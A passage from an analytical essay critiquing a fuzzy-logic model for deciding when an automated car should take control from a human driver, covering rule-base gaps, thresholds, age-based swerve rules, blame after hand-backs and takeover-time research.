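The gap also produces strange results. A car doing 100 mph with a distance reading of 10 and a lane reading of 7 gets 5.5, while a car doing 45 mph with a distance reading of 6 and a lane reading of 8 gets about 6.4. The model therefore takes control from the slower driver but not the faster one.

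A fuzzy rule base is complete if it has a rule for every possible input. Alzubi, Johanyák and Kovács (2019), in *Fuzzy Rule Interpolation Methods and FRI Toolbox*, explain that standard methods such as Mamdani's need a complete rule base, and that its size grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten inputs with two levels each make 1,024 combinations. If the rule base is sparse, meaning that no rule covers some inputs, the standard methods can't produce a conclusion for those inputs.

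Alzubi and colleagues review fuzzy rule interpolation, which estimates a conclusion from the nearest rules when no rule matches. The tailgating driver's readings are closer to "all high" than to "all low", so interpolation would probably favour intervention. But this result would depend on how distances are measured, and it would change if the designer rescaled an axis. Some interpolation methods can also produce malformed output sets, in which the left edge lies to the right of the right edge. With only eight combinations, writing the missing rules is easier than interpolating.

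### A cliff where there should be a slope

This model has very few of the gradual transitions that are the main attraction of fuzzy logic. When only the low-risk principle fires, the controller's output is between 4.67 and 4.77. When only the high-risk principle fires, it is between 6.41 and about 6.5. When no rule fires, it is 5.5. The output changes gradually between these levels only where both principles fire, which is 1% of the input space.

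For a car at 60 mph with a lane reading of 9.5, neither principle fires at a distance reading of 5, and the verdict is 5.50. At 5.01, the high-risk principle fires with a strength of 0.01 and the verdict jumps to 6.41, which is enough for the car to take control. Firing strength hardly affects the centroid, so even this weak firing has the same effect as a sharp cut-off at a distance reading of 5.

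### Conflicting rules

A rule base can also give conflicting answers. *Radial Fuzzy Systems* (Coufal, 2015) gives an example with two rules for steering a car when an obstacle is directly ahead. One rule steers left and the other steers right. Either would work alone, but together they produce an output shape with two humps, centred on 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right. The centroid of that shape is straight ahead, so the car hits the obstacle.

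Coufal shows that a stricter way of combining rules can detect the conflict. It treats each rule as a restriction and keeps only the actions that satisfy all of them. In this example, one rule fully accepts angles from 20 to 40 degrees left and the other from 20 to 40 degrees right. No angle satisfies both, so the conflict is visible before the car moves.

In Narayanan's model, opposite principles fire together when the readings are near the boundaries. At distance 5.5, lane 8 and 60 mph, both fire at 0.5, one for intervening and one against, and the controller outputs 5.46. That is almost the same as the default of 5.5, which it outputs when neither principle fires. Under the common variant that keeps the higher curve instead of adding the two, the outputs are exactly the same. An engineer who reads 5.5 in a log therefore can't tell whether both principles fired or neither did. Recording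 the firing strengths alongside the output would solve this, and MathWorks' software can provide them.

### Whether more risk can lower the verdict

A sensible verdict should also be monotone: if one risk rises while the others stay the same, the case for taking control should not get weaker. The model meets this condition because a higher reading can only weaken the low-risk principle and strengthen the high-risk one, and both changes either raise the verdict or leave it unchanged.

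In Narayanan's regression, the weight on distance risk is −0.09. The regression also includes the right/wrong and good/bad verdicts, which already contain most of the effect of distance, so the −0.09 is a correction to what those two verdicts predict. The negative sign can't mean that driving closer to the vehicle ahead weakens the case for intervention, because the model is monotone. It would be a mistake to use these weights to explain the car's decision to a driver or a court.

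Adding rules can easily destroy monotonicity. Suppose a designer starts to fill the gap by adding "if distance and lane are high risk and speed is low risk, taking control is right". For a car with a distance reading of 8 and a lane reading of 9.5, the new rule fires fully at 40 mph, and the right/wrong verdict is 7.71. At 60 mph the new rule and the old high-risk principle each fire at 0.5, and the verdict drops to 7.49. At 80 mph it is back at 7.71. The dip is too small to change the decision here, but it means that speeding up can weaken the case for intervention, a flaw that can't be seen in the wording of the rules.

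*Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (2026), which describes a fuzzy component for language models, gives a more recent example. It considers a rule that assigns each score to the category in which its membership is highest. If the membership curves have different widths, a wide curve can lie above a narrow one far from both centres, so a higher score may get a lower category. A check of a trained model at a million points found one such reversal. Choosing the category with the nearest centre instead makes reversals impossible, as a proof of a few lines shows. A car's designer could likewise test the rules on a dense grid of readings and, where possible, prove that reversals cannot occur.

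### What the simulation's numbers support

The gap also changes the meaning of the class percentages in Narayanan's simulation. Only 6.5% of his samples are grey, although the gap covers half the input space. This is mostly due to when the samples were taken.

The simulation uses variable time steps, which save computing time by taking few samples while little changes (MathWorks, *Variable Step Solvers in Simulink*). When no rule fires, both verdicts stay at 5.5, so the samples are far apart.

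The paper doesn't give formulas for the three signals, but sine waves that start in the middle of their ranges and rise fit the learned rules well. If distance and lane range from 0 to 10 and speed ranges from 0 to 100 mph, the distance reading falls back to 5 just as the speed reaches 85.4 mph, and both values are limits in VMR3. In this reconstruction, the shares of simulated time differ greatly from the shares of samples.

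| Class | Share of samples | Share of simulated time |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no reason to take control | 73.7% | 33.3% |
| 1, grey | 6.5% | 57.4% |
| 2, taking control is virtuous | 19.8% | 9.2% |

If this reconstruction is right, none of the model's principles applied for more than half of the run. The simulation recorded only 20 samples in that time and sampled the rest about twenty times as densely. Narayanan suggests that his neural network struggled with the grey class because it had so few examples. The sampling method caused this shortage, and fixed time steps would have removed it.

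All 61 samples in class 2 come from a single stretch that lasts less than a tenth of the run. The NNge algorithm scored 100% in cross-validation, but classifying these samples correctly requires very little generalisation, because a randomly held-back sample from this stretch usually has close neighbours on both sides in the training data.

The algorithm also had the controller's own inputs, and one of those two verdicts is enough to classify all 308 samples. In the learned rules, the verdict labelled good/bad is at most 5.46 in class 0, exactly 5.5 in class 1 and at least 7.03 in class 2. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that the three classes don't overlap, but almost none that the car has learned anything about when to intervene.

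A harder test would give the algorithm only the three sensor readings, train it on one set of signals and test it on others with different cycles. Even this test would measure only how closely the algorithm agrees with the model's own outputs.

### Control that passes to and fro

Narayanan's rule for hand-back has no condition of its own, because it uses the same verdict as the rule for intervention.

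Even if the car leaves control where it is in the grey state, the verdict can quickly cross the whole band from 5 to 6. For a car at 60 mph with a lane reading of 8, the verdict is 4.80 at a distance reading of 5.3 and 6.30 at 5.8. A half-point change in the distance reading therefore moves the verdict from "give the driver control" to "take control". If the scale covered gaps from 0 to 100 metres in equal steps, half a point would be 5.6 metres. A car closing on the one ahead at 5 mph covers that in two and a half seconds.

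The car's own actions could keep the cycle going. When the car takes control, it brakes and opens the gap, so the verdict falls and the driver gets control back. If the driver still wants to go faster than the vehicle ahead, the gap closes and the car intervenes again. The simulation couldn't show this because its signals were fixed.

### A repair

The gap is easy to close. Each reasoner can keep two principles, with weaker conditions:

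- If at least two of the three risks are high, taking control is right (or good).
- If at least two of the three risks are low, taking control is wrong (or bad).

"At least two" means distance and lane, or distance and speed, or lane and speed. Fuzzy logic normally takes the highest membership for "or", so the result is always the middle of the three memberships. For the driver at 90 mph, the high-risk memberships are 1, 0 and 1, so the first principle fires at 1.

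These principles are complete. With Narayanan's curves, every reading is either low risk or high risk to a degree of at least 0.5. At least two of the three readings must share the same label to that degree, so one of the principles always fires at 0.5 or more. The principles are also monotone, for the same reason as the original pair.

| Distance, lane, speed | Original verdict | Repaired verdict |
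|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 90 mph | 5.50 | 6.47 |
| 10, 7, 100 mph | 5.50 | 6.47 |
| 5, 9.5, 60 mph | 5.50 | 5.46 |
| 5.01, 9.5, 60 mph | 6.41 | 5.46 |
| 10, 3, 35 mph | 5.50 | 4.67 |

The car now takes control from the tailgating driver, and the verdict no longer changes abruptly at a distance of 5. The last row is more worrying. A driver at 35 mph who is almost touching the car ahead has only one high risk, so the verdict is 4.67. If the car were already in control, the old hand-back rule would return control to the driver.

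Returning control therefore needs a separate, stricter test. A system has hysteresis when its response depends on its earlier state as well as its present input, as in a thermostat that turns on and off at different temperatures.

Two thresholds on the verdict are not enough here, because the distance curves are so steep. With the repaired rules, a car in the middle of its lane at 70 mph gets 4.90 at a distance reading of 5.4 and 6.33 at 5.7. The lower threshold has to apply to the readings themselves. As an example, suppose that the car intervenes at a verdict of 6 or more, and starts to hand back only when the verdict has been below 5, the distance reading at most 4 and the lane reading at most 7 for five seconds. The lane reading is 5 throughout this sequence:

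| Distance | Speed (mph) | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 70 | 5.46 | the driver keeps control |
| 8 | 70 | 6.38 | the car intervenes |
| 5.5 | 65 | 5.46 | the car keeps control |
| 5.2 | 62 | 4.73 | the car keeps control, since the distance reading is above 4 |
| 4 | 60 | 4.67 | the car starts to hand back after five seconds |

The first and third rows have the same verdict but differ in who drives, as intended. A small fluctuation in the distance reading no longer changes who drives. However, the car keeps control after the danger has passed, which reduces the driver's autonomy.

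### The reply that it was only a demonstration

Narayanan could reply that he offered a demonstration and left the details of a real car to its designers. That is a good answer to complaints about particular numbers. It also partly answers the objection about the gap, because designers could choose curves that slope across the whole of each scale, so that at least one principle would fire at nearly every reading.

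The broader claim that a few uncontroversial principles free designers from having to foresee every situation is harder to defend. The original principles are uncontroversial because they apply only when all the readings agree. "Take control if two of the three risks are high" settles the mixed cases, but people can reasonably object to it. Some would let a very short gap justify intervention by itself, and others would never override a driver who is holding the lane. Using wider curves would be worse, because it would settle the same cases without anyone having to state the principle.

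The repair also leaves the model's inputs unchanged. The distance score still has no defined relation to metres or closing speed, so a score of 10 could describe either a queue moving at walking pace or a crash one second away.

The five seconds in the example only show that traffic has been calm for that long. They don't give the driver any notice or show whether the driver is awake. A designer could add the driver's attention as a fourth input, making sixteen combinations, and require the driver to confirm before the car hands over control. The car would then need a way to measure attention, a notice period based on how people actually respond, and a safe fallback if the driver never confirms.

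## The moral trade-offs written into the thresholds

A car can make the mistake of taking control from a driver who was coping, or of leaving control with a driver who then crashes. Better sensors may reduce both errors, but with any given set of sensors, a designer can reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

Suppose a fleet's sensors flag 100,000 close calls, the driver would crash without help in 100 of them, and an intervention always prevents the crash. The table gives invented results for three thresholds. Its last three columns show the total harm from both errors, with one needless intervention as the unit, for three opinions about how bad a crash is.

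| Threshold | Needless interventions | Crashes not prevented | Cost if a crash counts as 50 | Cost if it counts as 500 | Cost if it counts as 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20,000 | 5 | 20,250 | 22,500 | 45,000 |
| Middle | 3,000 | 20 | 4,000 | 13,000 | 103,000 |
| High | 200 | 50 | 2,700 | 25,200 | 250,200 |

Each threshold is best in one of the columns. The middle one is best only if a crash is as bad as 93 to 1,133 needless interventions, so a designer who chooses it is assuming a ratio in that range, perhaps without noticing. With a model based on expected utility, the designer would have to state the ratio explicitly.

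Because crashes are rare, most interventions are unnecessary even when the system works well. At the middle threshold, 80 of the car's 3,080 interventions (2.6%) prevent a crash. The drivers in the other 3,000 cases will reasonably think the car made a mistake.

Needless interventions can also cause crashes, for instance when the car brakes hard in front of a lorry. If one in a thousand causes a crash, the low threshold leads to 25 crashes in total, the middle one to 23 and the high one to about 50. A designer who cared only about crashes would then choose the middle threshold, so safety as well as respect for the driver can be a reason to avoid the low one.

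Bellet, Cunneen and colleagues (2019), in *From semi to fully autonomous vehicles*, cite an argument that a car that senses an avoidable threat has an ethical duty to intervene. They weigh this duty against the driver's autonomy and informed consent, and expect that drivers will have to agree in advance to give up control in an emergency. Advance consent makes a needless intervention less of an imposition on the driver, but passengers and people outside the car also bear the risk, and nobody asks them how high the threshold should be.

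The same people bear most of the risk of an early hand-back. Returning control to a driver who isn't ready may kill somebody, while waiting too long after the danger has passed only delays the driver's return to driving by some seconds. This imbalance is another reason for a stricter hand-back test, as long as the car can still drive safely while it waits.

### Where autonomy enters Narayanan's model

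In Narayanan's model, the car intervenes when the controller's verdict reaches 6. The verdict is about 4.7, 5.5 or 6.4 to 6.5 for nearly all readings, so any threshold from 5.6 to 6.4 produces the same decision in 99% of the input space. With a threshold of 5.5, the car would also intervene wherever no principle applies, and with 6.6 it would never intervene.

The input curves set the actual threshold. If the high-risk speed curve started at 60 mph instead of 40, every driver driving between those speeds with high distance and lane readings would keep control.

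Narayanan uses the good/bad reasoner to represent the driver's autonomy, but gives it the same inputs as the right/wrong reasoner. Those inputs don't show whether the driver is asleep or deliberately closing the gap before overtaking, or whether the driver is alone or has children in the back. Autonomy appears only in the shape of the good/bad reasoner's output curves, where "good" rises from 2 to 6 and "bad" falls from 4 to 8. In the right/wrong reasoner, "right" rises from 4 to 7 and "wrong" falls from 7 to 10.

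These numbers do not help protect the driver. When only the high-risk principle fires, the good/bad verdict is always above 6, which the controller counts as full support for intervention. The right/wrong verdict is always the weaker of the two, so it alone sets the controller's firing strength.

Deleting the good/bad conditions from the controller's two principles would make intervention less likely for the driver at 50 mph with readings of 8 and 9. The verdict would fall from 6.44 to 6.18, because the principle against taking control would then also fire weakly. For a driver with low readings throughout, the verdict would rise from 4.67 to 5.20. The reasoner that is supposed to represent autonomy therefore strengthens whichever decision is already favored.

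New output curves, such as those Narayanan suggests for a nursing robot, could weaken the case for intervention but not reverse it. Wherever the designer puts a curve that rises from left to right, its balance point is at or above 5.5, the middle of the scale. The good/bad reasoner therefore can't rate taking control as bad when all three risks are high. To do so, it would need a rule with a different condition, such as "if the driver is alert and already braking, taking control is bad".

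This also casts doubt on the claim that the principles are uncontroversial. Under one of them, taking control is good when all three risks are high, and "good" is meant to cover the effect on the driver's autonomy. Yet overriding people reduces their control over what happens to them, however dangerous their driving is. Narayanan could answer that a dead driver has no autonomy left, so preventing the crash preserves more choices than it removes. That view is respectable, but people disagree about how to trade present freedom for future freedom.

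Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) gave more weight to drivers' freedom. It held that even objectively unreasonable decisions, such as driving aggressively, express human autonomy, and concluded that "there is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom." This argument is strongest for risks that drivers impose on themselves, but tailgating at 90 mph also endangers the people in the car ahead.

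### Learning the trade-off from ethicists

Another way to set the threshold is to ask people to judge whole situations and have a program infer the principle behind their judgements. The Andersons, a computer scientist and a philosopher whose earlier work Narayanan criticises, built such a program, *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014). In one example, the question is whether the car should take control when the driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something.

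An ethicist scores each available action on five duties: preventing a collision, staying in the lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. Each score is a whole number, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. The program then subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's.

In the second case in the table below, the driver drifts in and out of the lane on a clear road. Taking control scores 1 for the lane and −1 for autonomy, and leaving the driver in control scores the reverse. The ethicist prefers taking control, so we subtract the scores for leaving the driver in control from those for taking it, which gives +2 for the lane and −2 for autonomy.

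| Situation | Ethicist's verdict |
|---|---|
| The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | leave the driver in control |
| The driver drifts in and out of the lane on a clear road | take control |
| The driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital | leave the driver in control |
| A lone driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | take control |
| The driver is far over the speed limit with no excuse | take control |
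| The driver hasn't braked for a person ahead, and time is running out | take control |

The program starts from a principle so general that it accepts any action as preferable to any other. It raises the minimum difference required on each feature until the principle no longer accepts any preference the ethicist rejected. If this also excludes a preference the ethicist endorsed, the program adds a new clause to cover it. From the six cases it learned that one action is preferable to another if at least one of these clauses holds:

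- It is better at keeping the car in its lane.
- It is better at preventing a collision.
- It is better at preventing imminent harm to people.
- It is better at keeping to the speed limit, and at most one point worse at preventing harm.
- It is at most one point worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm.

Autonomy appears only in the last clause, so it mostly works as a tie-breaker. The driver who moves into a clear lane keeps control because nothing else is at stake, while the driver heading for hospital keeps it because speeding may save a life. Narayanan's reasoners have no input for the driver's destination, and would rate taking control from that driver as right and good if the car were also close to the one ahead and near the edge of the lane.

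Six cases are too few, however. Suppose a driver leaves the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the car would stay in the lane if it took control. Taking control is better for staying in the lane, so it is preferable under the first clause. Leaving the driver in control is better for the pedestrian, so it is preferable under the third. Each action is therefore preferable to the other under the principle, which gives no way to choose between them. Adding this case to the training set would make the program tighten the lane clause, and Anderson and Anderson say that more cases would refine the principle.

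To test GenEth's judgements, five ethicists answered 28 questions from four fields, including medical care and search and rescue. They agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. This result is weaker than it looks because about 60% of the questions repeated training cases, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed on 85% of their answers. Only two of the driving questions were new, so the test provides very little evidence about GenEth's judgements on driving.

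Narayanan's objection to yes-or-no features doesn't apply to GenEth, because GenEth's features have degrees. GenEth widened its scale for harm from ±1 to ±2 when the hay bale case required it.

His objection about missing or inexact values still applies. People enter GenEth's numbers by hand, and the paper leaves it to other parts of a system to determine a feature's value at a given time and how probable that value is. Narayanan's model at least maps a risk score continuously to a decision, although he doesn't explain how to calculate two of the three scores.

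He also objects that values supplied by humans can carry human bias. Anderson and Anderson accept the human input and try to control it by relying on cases where ethicists agree. They argue that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists disagree. Nobody can trace a slope between 40 and 80 mph back to verdicts, but their program can trace each clause back to the cases that produced it, so a critic can object to a particular verdict, such as the one on the speeding driver.

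### The swerve dilemma

Narayanan also applies his method to a forced choice in which a child is crossing the road and the car is too close to stop. The car can brake and go straight on, or brake and swerve onto the pavement, where it will almost certainly kill an adult.

The right/wrong reasoner now receives two risks of death, each rated from 1 to 10, one for going straight and one for swerving. Swerving is right if the risk of going straight is high and the risk of swerving is low, and wrong in the opposite case. The good/bad reasoner receives only the age of the person ahead. If that person is young, taking avoiding action is good. If not, "not taking avoiding action is not bad". Narayanan says this does not make it acceptable to run over older pedestrians. He calls these principles uncontroversial too.

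On the age curves, a person counts as fully "young" up to age 20 and not at all "young" from 30, while the "not young" curve rises from 0 at 20 to 1 at 50. With these curves, the verdict on avoiding action falls from 6.94 for a 20-year-old to 3.97 for a 30-year-old.

Narayanan varied the inputs in a simulation and collected 26 samples. Their average verdict was 5.52 and their median 6.02. He used the median as the dividing line, with swerving above it and going straight below. This means that about half the samples had to end up on each side, whatever the situations were. The NNge algorithm then learned three rules:

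| Age of the person ahead | Other conditions | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 30.1 or over | right/wrong verdict on swerving 3.23 to 7.77; good/bad verdict 3.54 to 3.94 | go straight |
| 0.2 to 20 | risk of going straight at least 3.6; right/wrong at least 7.71; good/bad at least 6.96 | swerve |
| 2.6 to 24.9 | risk of swerving at least 7.92; right/wrong 3.25 to 5.5; good/bad at least 6.3 | go straight |

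The range from 3.23 to 7.77 in the first rule is a range of verdicts on whether swerving is right or wrong, though Narayanan explains it as a moderate to high risk of death from swerving. The verdict is 7.77 when swerving is clearly right, because going straight is deadly and swerving is safe. The rule therefore sends the car straight at a person over 30 even when it could swerve with little risk to anybody.

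A hand calculation with the supplement's curves gives the same result. If going straight is deadly and swerving is safe, the verdict is 6.51 when a ten-year-old is ahead and 5.97 when a sixty-year-old is. The car swerves for the child but hits the older person, because 5.97 is 0.05 below the median, which is the dividing line. If the dividing line were the middle of the scale, 5.5, the car would have swerved for both. It would also swerve for the older person if the model kept the higher of the two output curves instead of adding them, since that would raise the verdict to 6.05.

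This example is the best test of Narayanan's claim that his method limits human bias. The machine-learned rules discriminate by age because their designer specified that age matters. Narayanan replies that people will always disagree about dilemmas, and that the important thing is for the car to give reasons that designers can improve. The reasons here do make the problem visible, and it would have been harder to find in a neural network.

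### The German rule on personal features

The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving ruled out this kind of design nineteen months before Narayanan's paper. Its ninth rule strictly prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, gave the same answer about choosing between a child and an older person in the Technical University of Munich's online interview *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*.

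The ninth rule also forbids those who create a traffic risk from sacrificing people who have no part in it. An adult on the pavement clearly has no part in it, so the swerve would probably break the rule even without the age sensor. According to the eighth rule, no one can program a choice between two lives in a way that is ethically beyond question, because such choices depend on the actual situation and on unpredictable behaviour. The commission prefers cars that drive defensively enough to avoid dilemmas.

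It did allow general programming that reduces the number of injuries, and compared this to vaccination. Before anyone knows who will be harmed, a program that lowers everybody's risk equally is in everybody's interest. A preference for the young is not, since it lowers the risk to some people by raising it for others. Its defenders could reply that everyone is young once and gains from the preference then, but people who are already over 30 when the cars arrive would face the higher risk without having had the benefit.

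The commission's members rejected sacrificing one person to save several, but could not agree on what a car should do when all those people are already in immediate danger.

Handing the choice to the driver is itself a moral decision, because it changes who is likely to die. In surveys for *Willingness to take responsibility*, 88.2% of participants chose to take over when the car's path would sacrifice them and save pedestrians. Even among those whose own intention matched the car's, 77.4% chose to take over. The situations were imagined and lacked the time pressure of a real one, but the answers suggest that a car that hands back control in a dilemma in effect favours its driver.

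### Which human reasons should count

Most driving decisions are less dramatic. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts, 12 from academia and six from industry, about what an automated car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. In their main case, the car is taking a commuter to an important meeting and comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but double yellow lines forbid crossing into it.

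The experts' answers fell into thirteen categories of reasons. They consistently put safety first and were somewhat flexible about traffic rules. Trade-offs involving efficiency, comfort and public acceptance were more delicate. Suryana and colleagues propose that a car should put safety first and break a rule only if it has a good justification and strict obedience would defeat an important value.

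This ordering is sensible, but it isn't enough to set a threshold for intervention. Putting safety first means counting a crash as much worse than a needless intervention, but the best threshold depends on how much worse, as the table of errors shows. The interviews were also more about the car's manoeuvres than about who should drive, and the researchers recruited their experts through their own networks and by referral.

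The study uses the theory of meaningful human control, which came out of the debate on autonomous weapons. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) explains the theory's two conditions. Tracking requires the system to respond to relevant human reasons, such as the wish not to injure anybody. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to know that they may be morally responsible for its behaviour.

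Narayanan's model tracks only the reasons that show up in distance, lane position and speed, so it can't respond to a trip to hospital or a driver's deliberate manoeuvre. Whether it should is open to debate, since a driver's reasons may conflict with those of other road users and lawmakers, and both count under the theory. Calvert and colleagues describe the theory as a philosophy of control, not a theory of how to operate a vehicle. It can show that a rule leaves out a reason, but it doesn't give a value for the threshold.

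### Blame after a late hand-back

Tracing is the harder condition to meet for a car that returns control at the last moment. The driver has the steering wheel and the legal responsibility, but may have no time to understand the situation. Calvert and colleagues call this nominal responsibility and doubt that it is reasonable. One driver interviewed for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) complained that the car "dumps me out of autopilot whenever things get slightly confusing".

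Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that such a driver, as the nearest human, can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of an impact to protect the people inside.

One of her main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

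Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take control, so after that time only the human can be at fault. A fixed notice period for drivers could have the same effect if courts and the public treat every crash after the deadline as the driver's failure.

An experiment supports her account of blame. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave 250 people one of five stories in which a partly automated car suddenly asks its driver to take over, the driver fails and the car crashes. The driver is either attentive or has spent a shorter or longer time distracted by the car's entertainment system or lost in thought.

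On a 100-point scale, participants gave the vehicle about 65 points less responsibility than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. They recognised that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but this did not significantly affect how much they blamed these drivers. They blamed drivers about equally whether their minds had wandered or they had chosen to read the news.

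The last result matters because one could reply to Elish that drivers who agree to watch the road and then choose to look away are responsible for being unready, even if they can do nothing in the final second. That reply is fair to a driver who reads the news at Level 2. It is less fair to one whose mind wanders, which is hard to prevent during long periods of supervision, and it doesn't apply at Level 3, where the driver is allowed to look away.

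The human does not always take the blame. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites an experiment in which people held manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash by an autonomous vehicle than for one by a human driver. Beckers and colleagues report that blame also shifts to the vehicle or its maker when a driver cannot override a fully autonomous car. The risk of a moral crumple zone therefore seems greatest in partly automated cars, where the driver has a steering wheel but may not have time to use it.

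Elish also limits her claim to public perceptions, not legal liability, and accepts that people sometimes blame the machine. For example, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press reported a computer error, even though months of investigation had already found the manufacturer at fault.

Blame can also influence behaviour before a crash. According to *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), partial automation can weaken drivers' sense of responsibility for what the car does, even though they remain legally accountable. Warning drivers that they will be liable may do little to restore it if they no longer feel they are driving.

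The German commission's rules would put more of the burden on the car. Its software must make abrupt hand-backs almost unnecessary. In an emergency, the car must reach a safe condition without human help, and if there is no time to return control, it must keep it. Responsibility for crashes shifts towards manufacturers and operators as their systems take over more of the driving, and the car must record who is in control and when that changes.

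Bellet and colleagues note that German law already requires highly automated cars to store part of this record, the time and position of each change of control. However, storing only that could make the problem worse, because it might prove only that the driver had control at the moment of impact. To judge whether the driver had a fair chance, an investigator would also need to know when the car first detected the problem, when it made the takeover request and what the driver was doing at the time.

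## How long drivers need to take over

A driver has a fair chance of taking over safely only if the car allows enough time to look up, understand the traffic and start driving. Researchers have measured this time in many experiments, mostly in driving simulators, and any rule for handing back control has to fit their results.

### How a takeover experiment works

The participant sits in a simulator, which may be a gaming wheel in front of three screens or a complete car cockpit surrounded by projectors. After the participant has practised, the simulated car drives itself along a motorway while they watch a video, read or play a game. A takeover request then interrupts them. At that moment, the car is a set number of seconds, called the time budget, away from a hazard such as roadworks or a stationary car.

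The researchers measure how soon the participant starts to drive, and the result depends on what counts as driving. Liang and colleagues describe two readings of the international standard. Under one, manual driving starts with the first physical sign of readiness, such as putting hands on the wheel or pressing the button for manual mode. Under the other, it starts with the first deliberate control input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. Their review uses the second reading, partly because the time people take to get physically ready varies little between situations.

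It is harder to measure how well the participant drives. Collisions are the clearest sign of failure, but a mild hazard may produce none. Researchers therefore often calculate the time to collision, which is the gap to another road user divided by the closing speed, and report its lowest value during the takeover. A driver can score well on this measure by braking hard, even if the braking frightens everyone in the car. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of a takeover's outcome in the literature but no agreed standard. Two research teams can therefore recommend different time budgets simply because they define a good takeover differently.

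### Takeover times and time budgets in the literature

The review, whose search covered 2010 to 2025, found no single takeover time that fits all situations. It cites a 2019 meta-analysis of 520 cases by Zhang and colleagues, in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds.

Liang and colleagues identify 23 factors that affect takeover time. Some, such as the road, the traffic, the weather and the car's warnings, determine how demanding the situation is. The others, such as age, drowsiness and awareness of the surroundings, determine what the driver can manage. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took over in 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic. A phone conversation added between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds. Older drivers were about as quick in that experiment, but were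 0.7 seconds slower than younger ones in another, where both groups had been reading. Within each of Körber's groups the standard deviation was about 1 to 1.4 seconds, at least as large as the difference in average time between light and dense traffic.

The time budget also affects takeover time, because people tend to take longer when they have more time. When Wu and colleagues (2024) tested budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds, the mean takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. A fast response to a short budget therefore shows how quickly people can act under pressure, but they may have needed more time.

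Experimenters have most often given distracted drivers 7 seconds. Gold and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers with this budget still had a poor grasp of the situation around them. The budgets that researchers recommend run from 5 to 15 seconds, and Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed value can suit everybody. They propose that the car should predict the driver's takeover time and add a buffer:

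time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer.

Across ten experiments in the review, the recommended time budget exceeded the observed takeover time by an average of 6.00 seconds. Takeovers averaged 2.65 seconds, so the driver would have more than three times as long as the average takeover takes. But this buffer depends heavily on which budgets the experimenters tested. In eight of the eleven experiments the review lists, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Wan and Wu (2018) tested budgets of up to a minute and recommended 10 seconds.

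A budget can also be too long. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues expect outcomes to improve with more time, peak and then decline, though they haven't yet measured this. They expect the decline to be moderate because it comes mainly from inefficiency and annoyance, while safety stays high. If they are right, a budget a few seconds too long does much less harm than one a few seconds too short.

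The bigger difficulty with an adaptive budget is that the car can't always choose it. At 100 km/h (62 mph), a 10-second budget requires the car to identify the problem 278 metres ahead. It can do this for a motorway exit on its map. But if its sensors first detect a stationary car at 150 metres, the driver has 5.4 seconds unless the car slows down, however much time the system predicts they will need.

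### Why the average is the wrong basis for a threshold

Most drivers take over within a few seconds, but a small number take several times as long. The time budget has to be long enough for these slower drivers.

*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (Peng, Chen and Chen, 2022) reports an experiment that shows the size of this tail. Thirty drivers each went through 18 scenarios, making 540 takeovers. The car followed another at 80 km/h (50 mph) while the driver watched videos on a tablet. At the takeover request, the car in front held its speed or braked at 2 or 4 m/s². The gap between the cars was 2, 3 or 4 seconds, and the weather was clear or lightly foggy.

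Drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to press the button for manual driving, then another 3.89 seconds to brake, accelerate or steer. Peng and colleagues call the time between pressing the button and acting the control time. The longest control time was 21.20 seconds.

Their paper gives means, standard deviations and maxima but no percentiles. These can be estimated with a lognormal curve, a common choice for response times because it has a long tail on the right. If *m* is the mean and *s* the standard deviation, the curve has the parameters

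σ² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²)  and  μ = ln *m* − σ²/2,

and 99% of control times are shorter than exp(μ + 2.326σ). When the car in front braked hard, *m* was 2.72 seconds and *s* was 1.34, so σ = 0.466, μ = 0.892 and the 99% point is 7.2 seconds. The same calculation for all three conditions gives the following control times, in seconds.

| Car in front | Mean | 95% are faster than | 99% are faster than | Longest of 180, estimated | Longest of 180, observed |
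|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds its speed | 5.29 | 12.5 | 19.5 | 22.5 | 21.2 |
| Brakes at 2 m/s² | 3.65 | 7.3 | 10.3 | 11.4 | 11.9 |
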